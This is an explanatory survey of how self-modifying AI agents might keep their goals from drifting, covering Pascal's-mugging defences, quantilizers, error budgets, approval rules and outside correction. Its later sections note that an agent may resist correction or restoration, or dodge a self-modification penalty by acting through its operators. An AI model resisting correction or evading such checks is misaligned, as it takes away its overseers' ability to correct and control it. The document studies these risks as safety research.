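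An agent gains less from a reputation for refusing promises than from one for refusing threats. If a genuine mugger offers N lives for five dollars, an agent known to refuse loses the offer. An agent with unbounded utility might therefore make itself immune to threats but stay open to promises. This reasoning extends Miller and colleagues' proposal, which covers only threats.

The rewrite could also change more than the agent intends, because blackmail is hard to define. Miller and colleagues compare it with hard bargaining, such as when a negotiator refuses to accept less than $80 out of $100, and with a café that won't serve a coffee until the customer pays. An agent that rewrote its goal to dislike giving in to demands might refuse ordinary trades.

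### Preferences settled along the way

Armstrong has also proposed "unlosing" agents, which do not start with a complete utility function. Such an agent's preferences may have gaps or be circular. It has a rule against pointless losses, and it settles its preferences as choices come up.

For example, suppose an agent in San Francisco prefers Oakland to San Francisco, San Jose to Oakland, and San Francisco to San Jose. It might pay for a taxi to Oakland and another to San Jose, then notice that a third ride would take it back to where it started, and stay put. The more choices it faces, the more it behaves like an ordinary expected-utility maximiser.

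An unlosing agent that expects only a few thousand muggings in its life can decide to refuse them all. If it expected 3↑↑↑↑3 independent offers, it would pay every time, because some of the muggers would almost certainly be genuine. The agent therefore acts as if its utility were bounded when there are few muggers in its world, and as if it were unbounded when there are enough of them.

One critic replied that no agent could afford to pay so many muggers unless five dollars meant almost nothing to it. Another pointed out that the offers would not be independent. If the agent has misjudged how likely muggers are to be honest, it has probably made the same mistake about all of them, so paying more muggers does not make a success likely.

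Critics also objected that the agent can still choose badly without going in circles. Suppose a lottery assigns it to one of the three cities, and it then has two chances to pay $1 to move to a city it prefers. It may pay both times and end up no better off than if it had paid $2 at the start for a random city. Armstrong replied that the agent would never pay $2 for a random city if it could have one for nothing, and that it could look ahead and break the circle before paying. The critics answered that an agent that always did this would already be an ordinary expected-utility maximiser.

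Value drift is hard to define for such an agent. The usual test is whether the agent would choose its new behaviour under its original goal, but this test cannot be applied where the agent originally had no preference. The order of events also matters more than it would for other agents. An early mugging or mistake might create a preference that guides everything the agent does later, and no earlier preference would count against it. This is an inference from the design, not an objection the critics raised.

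### Whether an agent would keep its defence

An agent with bounded utility has a good reason to keep the bound, because it judges every rewrite by its current goal, and the bound is part of that goal. A successor with unbounded utility would give away resources for tiny chances of vast rewards, which the present agent regards as a waste. This reason fails if the agent is so close to its ceiling that it can no longer tell a good successor from a bad one.

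An agent with the leverage penalty will normally keep it, because it judges successors by its present beliefs. But it might drop the penalty if it chose one policy for all of its copies and compared worlds of different sizes, since Mennen showed that this calculation can conflict with the penalty.

Probability discounting is the least stable of the three. Armstrong examines a version of it in *Anti-Pascaline agent*. The agent chooses a complete plan for all its future decisions. When it evaluates a plan, it caps the best and worst outcomes at levels the plan is unlikely to go beyond. Armstrong then asks what threshold the agent would give to a successor that judges each decision separately.

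Suppose the first agent's threshold is 1%. The successor may have a chance to buy coupons, which cost almost nothing and pay 1 unit with a small probability:

| What the successor may be offered | What the first agent wants | Threshold it gives the successor |
|---|---|---|
| One coupon with a 0.75% chance | Refuse | Can stay at 1% |
| Two separate coupons, each with a 0.75% chance | Buy both | Below 0.75% |
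| A 50% chance of being offered one coupon with a 1.5% chance | Refuse | Above 1.5% |

In the second case, the two coupons together have about a 1.5% chance of paying out, which is high enough to count, but the successor would reject each one separately. In the third, the first agent sees only a 0.75% chance of a payout, but if the offer came, the successor would see 1.5% and buy. The threshold can therefore rise or fall from one version to the next, even though no version makes a mistake. Armstrong proves that the first agent will copy itself if the successor also chooses a complete plan and has learned only facts that don't affect the agent's utility.

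Once the agent has chosen its plan, it maximises ordinary expected utility with the plan's caps. If it sticks to the plan, it has in effect turned probability discounting into bounded utility, and from then on it has the same reason to keep the bound as any other bounded agent.

A commenter argued, much as Mennen did, that an agent that refuses such long shots doesn't really have unbounded utility, and concluded that the designers should correct its utility function directly. Armstrong replied that many people believe similar lives deserve equal weight, which leads to unbounded utility, but still don't want muggers to exploit them. The caps let an agent follow that principle in most cases. Because the caps depend on how likely each outcome is, the designers don't have to pick a maximum value in advance.

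Another commenter suggested that the agent could get around its own threshold by setting up an "insurance company" to buy unlikely prizes from its successors at a fair price. Each successor would receive a guaranteed payment, so it would have a reason to accept even the smallest chances. The scheme makes sense for the first agent if the company can pool enough prizes that at least one is likely to pay out. The first agent would still ignore a single mugger's offer, because it would be as unlikely to pay out as before.

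## Checks that stop errors from accumulating

Bounded utility, the leverage penalty and probability discounting all apply to one decision or plan at a time. None of them tracks the value already lost through earlier decisions, which a check against gradual drift must do. Suppose again that an agent loses 0.1% of its remaining value in each of a thousand rewrites. A rule against losing more than 1% in any single rewrite would allow all of them. Applying the same 1% limit to the total loss since the original version would stop the agent after ten rewrites.

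### A limit on each choice

An agent called a quantilizer can be safe from extreme choices and still accumulate errors. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes the design, which came from the researcher Jessica Taylor. The agent starts with a trusted distribution of acts, such as the probability that a person would take each one. It ranks the acts by expected utility, keeps the top fraction q, and picks from those at random.

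With q at 0.1, no act can become more than ten times as likely as it was in the trusted distribution. The expected harm from anything the utility function leaves out is therefore at most ten times what it would be under the trusted distribution. *When to use quantilization* explains that this guarantee assumes designers may forget some harms when they write the goal but are unlikely to forget the mistakes they often make themselves.

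This works against a mugger no matter how much he promises. If people hand over their wallets to such muggers once in a million encounters, the quantilizer does so at most once in 100,000. A vast promise can move paying to the top of the ranking, but it can't raise the probability of paying above that limit.

If the bad act is building a successor that maximises expected utility without restraint, doing it once would be enough to end the protection. MIRI argues that a quantilizer will avoid this act if the trusted distribution treats it as bizarre. If the act has a probability of 10^−6 under that distribution, the quantilizer takes it with a probability of at most 10^−5 per choice. But over 100,000 independent choices at that maximum rate, the expected number of such acts is one, and the chance of at least one is about 63%.

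Taylor showed that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. One reason is that a harmful plan can consist of several slightly unusual acts. If a disaster takes five acts in a row, each with a 1% chance in the trusted distribution, the sequence has a probability of 10^−10. A quantilizer that chooses one act at a time might take each with a 10% chance, which raises the probability of the sequence to 10^−5. If it chose whole plans instead, the probability would be at most 10^−9. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* develops a version that chooses a policy for many steps and gives an algorithm showing that this is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimisation.

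The trusted distribution also has to stay the same. If each successor used its predecessor's behaviour as its trusted distribution, the second version would choose from the top 10% of the top 10%, or the top 1% of the original. The sixth would choose from the top millionth, and an act that originally had a one-in-a-million chance could become certain. This follows from the definition of a quantilizer, though it isn't in the sources.

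### An error budget

An error budget sets a limit for the whole chain and divides it among the steps. In the copying model, each successor copies a number in the goal with a small error. If the total change must stay below 0.01 over a million copies, each copy may add only 10^−8 when the errors all go in the same direction. Random errors could typically be as large as 10^−5, though about a third of chains would still end up over the limit. An agent that can't rule out a bias has to use the 10^−8 limit.

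Equal shares only work if the agent knows how many changes lie ahead. Otherwise, it can give change number k a share of 1/(k(k+1)), which is half of the budget for the first change, a sixth for the second, and a twelfth for the third. These shares never add up to more than the whole budget, however many changes there are.

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) uses a budget of this kind. A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful. The paper replaces the proof with a statistical test. The system can search for improvements by any method, but it must then freeze its candidate and compare it with the current version on fresh data. The budget is the total probability of a mistake, divided among the tests. If it is 5%, the first test may have a 2.5% chance of passing a change that isn't an improvement, and the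 tenth only a 0.045% chance. The chance of ever adopting such a change is then at most 5%, even if each step depends on the ones before.

They tried this on a program that adjusted its own settings for numerical integration, with 2,000 runs of 40 rounds each. When the program adopted any change that looked better on eight samples, 76.5% of runs included at least one change that didn't help. With the budget, none did, and the final success rate rose from 75.8% to 77.7%, but this took about 8.9 times as many evaluations. An ordinary 5% test on each change, with no limit on the total, also accepted no unhelpful changes and needed fewer evaluations than the budget. The result therefore supports careful testing more than it supports budgeting.

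In artificial simulations, the budget cut the share of runs with a mistake from between 3% and 4% to about 0.2%. But nearly all the mistakes it prevented were changes with no effect, and the final scores were lower because the stricter tests rejected more real improvements. One modest improvement had a 29% chance of passing at the 5% level but less than a 5% chance at the level set for the tenth test. Wu and colleagues also prove that if the strength of evidence from any one test has a fixed limit, the expected number of changes the system will ever adopt is finite, so it eventually stops improving.

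The guarantee holds only if no change can alter the test, the data or the record of the budget. It therefore doesn't cover an agent that can rewrite everything about itself. It also can't fix a score that measures the wrong thing.

The budget must also count losses without time discounting. In Theorem 7, the collapse at step 918 reduces the first agent's discounted value by only about 0.0099, so a budget of 0.01 in discounted value would allow it. A new test at step 918 would catch the problem, because the new policy would immediately do worse than the old one. But if a single policy contained an instruction to stop working at step 918, an earlier test of its current performance would miss the problem. These points are inferences from combining the two papers.

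### Comparison with the original

Another approach is to compare each new version with the original instead of the previous one. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) studied this choice for diagnostic software that keeps changing after regulators approve it. In drug trials, a new treatment may be approved if it is "not much worse" than an existing one. If each trial compares the new drug with the last one approved, quality can decline step by step, which researchers call bio-creep.

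Feng and colleagues simulated several approval rules with a tolerance of 0.05. In one simulation, the developer proposed versions that gradually got worse. Each was 0.025 worse on one measure and 0.0125 better on the other, and the two measures took turns. In another, the versions improved for 15 steps and then alternated between ten steps of decline and ten of improvement. These were the final average sensitivities, meaning the share of sick patients that the software correctly identified:

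| Approval rule | Gradual decline (200 steps) | Rises and falls (100 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the first version | 0.788 | 0.697 |
| Compare with the latest version | 0.715 | 0.801 |
| Compare with the first version | 0.779 | 0.749 |
| Compare with every approved version, with an error budget | 0.778 | 0.799 |

In the first simulation, comparing proposals with the latest version let quality decline, while comparing them with the first version kept it nearly constant. In the second, comparing with the first version failed to protect later gains, because a proposal could lose much of the improvement and still beat the original. Comparing with every approved version worked well in both simulations but was slower to accept good changes. In a third simulation, where every proposal was a large improvement, sensitivity averaged 0.753 over the run under this rule and 0.790 when the simulated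 regulator approved everything.

Checking each version of an agent's goal against the original keeps the goal within the set tolerance of the original after any number of steps, apart from measurement errors. It also preserves any mistake in the original. If the designers gave animal welfare too little weight, a later version that corrected this would look like drift.

The method also fails if the standard it uses changes. Herd and colleagues discuss an agent that aims to make as many diamonds as possible. Its designers define a diamond by how its carbon atoms are arranged, but the agent may misapply that definition once it learns about quarks and thinks of matter in other terms, even though the wording would still match the original exactly. A stored copy of the original agent could judge its successors, but it wouldn't understand what they had since learned.

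Fixing the goal in place can make this worse. Herd and colleagues describe a Christian who loses their faith but still believes in helping the poor. The value survived because helping the poor, which began as a means of following God's word, had become valuable in itself. An agent that never let a means become a goal would lack this protection, so its values would be more exposed to drift when its beliefs changed.

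A slightly wrong measure of reward does less damage if it stays the same. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* that if the measured reward is never off by more than ε, the true gain from the first version to the last is at most 2ε smaller than the measured gain, regardless of the number of updates. If ε is 0.01, for example, the true gain is at most 0.02 smaller.

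### A theory of reliable self-evolution

The rest of the theory, from September 2026, concerns agents that keep the same language model but rewrite their own harness, meaning the prompts, code and tools around it. Such an agent usually learns from tasks it has failed, and a change that fixes those may spoil tasks it used to complete. Cai and colleagues therefore set a condition for accepting a change:

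gain from failed tasks > (1 − Z) × δ

Here Z is the agent's current failure rate, and δ is the largest average change in reward that the rule allows on tasks the agent previously completed. If the agent fails 40% of the time and δ is 0.05, losses on those tasks can lower the overall average by at most 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03. If fixing failures adds 0.05 to the overall average, the net improvement is therefore at least 0.02.

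In practice the agent has only estimates of these numbers. The acceptance rule requires that the estimated gain on failed tasks be high enough and the estimated change on other tasks be small enough. The guaranteed improvement must also stay positive after allowing for errors in the estimates.

Over many updates, this works like the budget of Wu and colleagues. If the chances of a mistaken estimate add up to at most 5% over the whole run, the total improvement is at least the sum of the guaranteed gains with 95% probability. The number of updates is also limited, because the average reward can't exceed 1. An agent that starts at 0.6 and gains at least 0.02 with each update can make at most 20 updates.

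An agent could improve on average while becoming much worse at something its designers cared about. Cai and colleagues give a limit on how far performance on individual tasks can move from the first version, but it is loose. With the figures above and a failure rate that stayed near 40%, the limit would exceed 1, the largest change possible, after two updates. The guarantee also weakens if the mix of tasks changes. Over 20 steps, a shift of 0.001 per step could cancel a gain of 0.02.

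The rule stops approving changes before the agent is perfect, because it treats the full allowed change on completed tasks as a possible loss. With δ at 0.05 and a failure rate of 2%, it can't approve any further change once the average reward reaches about 0.95. Cai and colleagues offer a second rule that measures each candidate's actual losses and can approve changes beyond this point. But in the worst case, halving the remaining room for improvement at least doubles the minimum number of evaluations needed, whatever method the agent uses.

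Cai and colleagues tested the approach on DS-1000, a set of data-science coding problems. Three methods of generating changes produced 96 candidates each, and the rule accepted only two of the 288. When the researchers ran the candidates again on separate tasks, between 26% and 38.5% appeared to meet the target, depending on the method, although these estimates were very uncertain. They also looked more closely at one rejected candidate. Its estimated gain on failed tasks was 0.146, above the required 0.05, but the rule used a cautious lower estimate of 0.038. Further runs supported a real improvement. The experiment shows how many good changes a strict check can miss, but it didn't follow a long chain of updates, so it doesn't test whether the rule stops errors from accumulating.

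### A charge for self-modification

Tětek and colleagues assume that the agent's utility function neither rewards nor punishes self-modification. Designers could instead penalize every change the agent makes to itself. The following analysis is an inference from the definition of an ε-optimizer, not a published result.

Suppose ε is 0.01 and each modification carries a penalty of 0.02. A rewrite that brings no benefit leaves the agent 0.02 worse off than doing nothing, which is more than ε, so the agent must refuse it. If the agent stays unmodified and still chooses within ε of the best option at the next step, it must refuse again for the same reason. Time discounting doesn't reduce the penalty, because the agent always incurs it at the moment of the change.

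The agent must also refuse any improvement worth less than 0.01. It would reject a thousand separate improvements worth 0.009 each, even though together they would add up to 9 units. It could avoid most of the penalties by combining the improvements into one large rewrite, but that would be harder to check than a series of small changes.

The protection weakens once a rewrite is valuable enough to justify the charge. The first agent discounts charges that its successor will incur later. With γ at 0.99, it counts a charge of 0.02 as slightly less than 0.01 if the successor incurs it 69 steps later. It might therefore accept a successor that will make a needless change at that point.

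Designers would also have to define self-modification. Tětek and colleagues point out that for an agent that is part of its environment, there may be no clear boundary between changing itself and changing the world. An agent could avoid the penalty for self-modification by changing itself indirectly, for example through its operators. Unless the penalty exempts changes that people request, it also gives the agent a reason to resist those changes.

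### Correction from outside

The main theorem also assumes that nobody can correct the agent. Tětek and colleagues say one can read their results as an argument for much more research on how people could correct agents.

Occasional correction can prevent a lot of drift. If people restore a goal's original weight every 100 copies, biased errors of 0.0001 per copy never add up to more than 0.01.

Restoring the whole agent every 100 steps would also limit the losses in Theorem 7. If ε is 0.01 and γ is 0.99, the agent multiplies a loss at step 100 by about 0.37, so a discounted loss of 0.01 over those 100 steps is at most about 0.027 undiscounted, out of a possible 100. This is another inference. It assumes that the agent starts each cycle within ε of the best choice, that no step earns more than it would under the best policy, and that the agent doesn't resist or plan around being restored.

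The agent may well resist correction, since it judges the correction by its current goal, even if that goal has drifted. The correction must also undo the change everywhere it is stored. For example, Tallam's agent kept most of its changed style when Tallam restored its description but not its memories. Some damage is permanent even if the correction succeeds, since restoring an earlier version doesn't bring back resources the agent has used.

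Herd and colleagues consider giving an agent the goal of checking with people. They point out that an instruction such as "check with me before you do anything I might not like" is almost as open to reinterpretation as the goal it protects. They think an instruction to obey a carefully defined group of people seems somewhat more promising, but outsiders might exploit the definition to take control of the agent.

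People can't examine a million modifications one by one, so outside correction would probably have to work alongside automatic checks. For medical software, Feng and colleagues propose that experts carry out a full review every couple of years, with an automatic rule approving updates in between. Their automatic rules could not control errors indefinitely without becoming too strict to approve many good changes.

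Reviewers can also notice that the original goal was wrong, which comparing the agent's behavior with that goal can't reveal. To do this, they have to judge the agent by what its designers wanted, not only by the goal the designers wrote down. If the reviewers' values have changed, their corrections could introduce drift instead of removing it.
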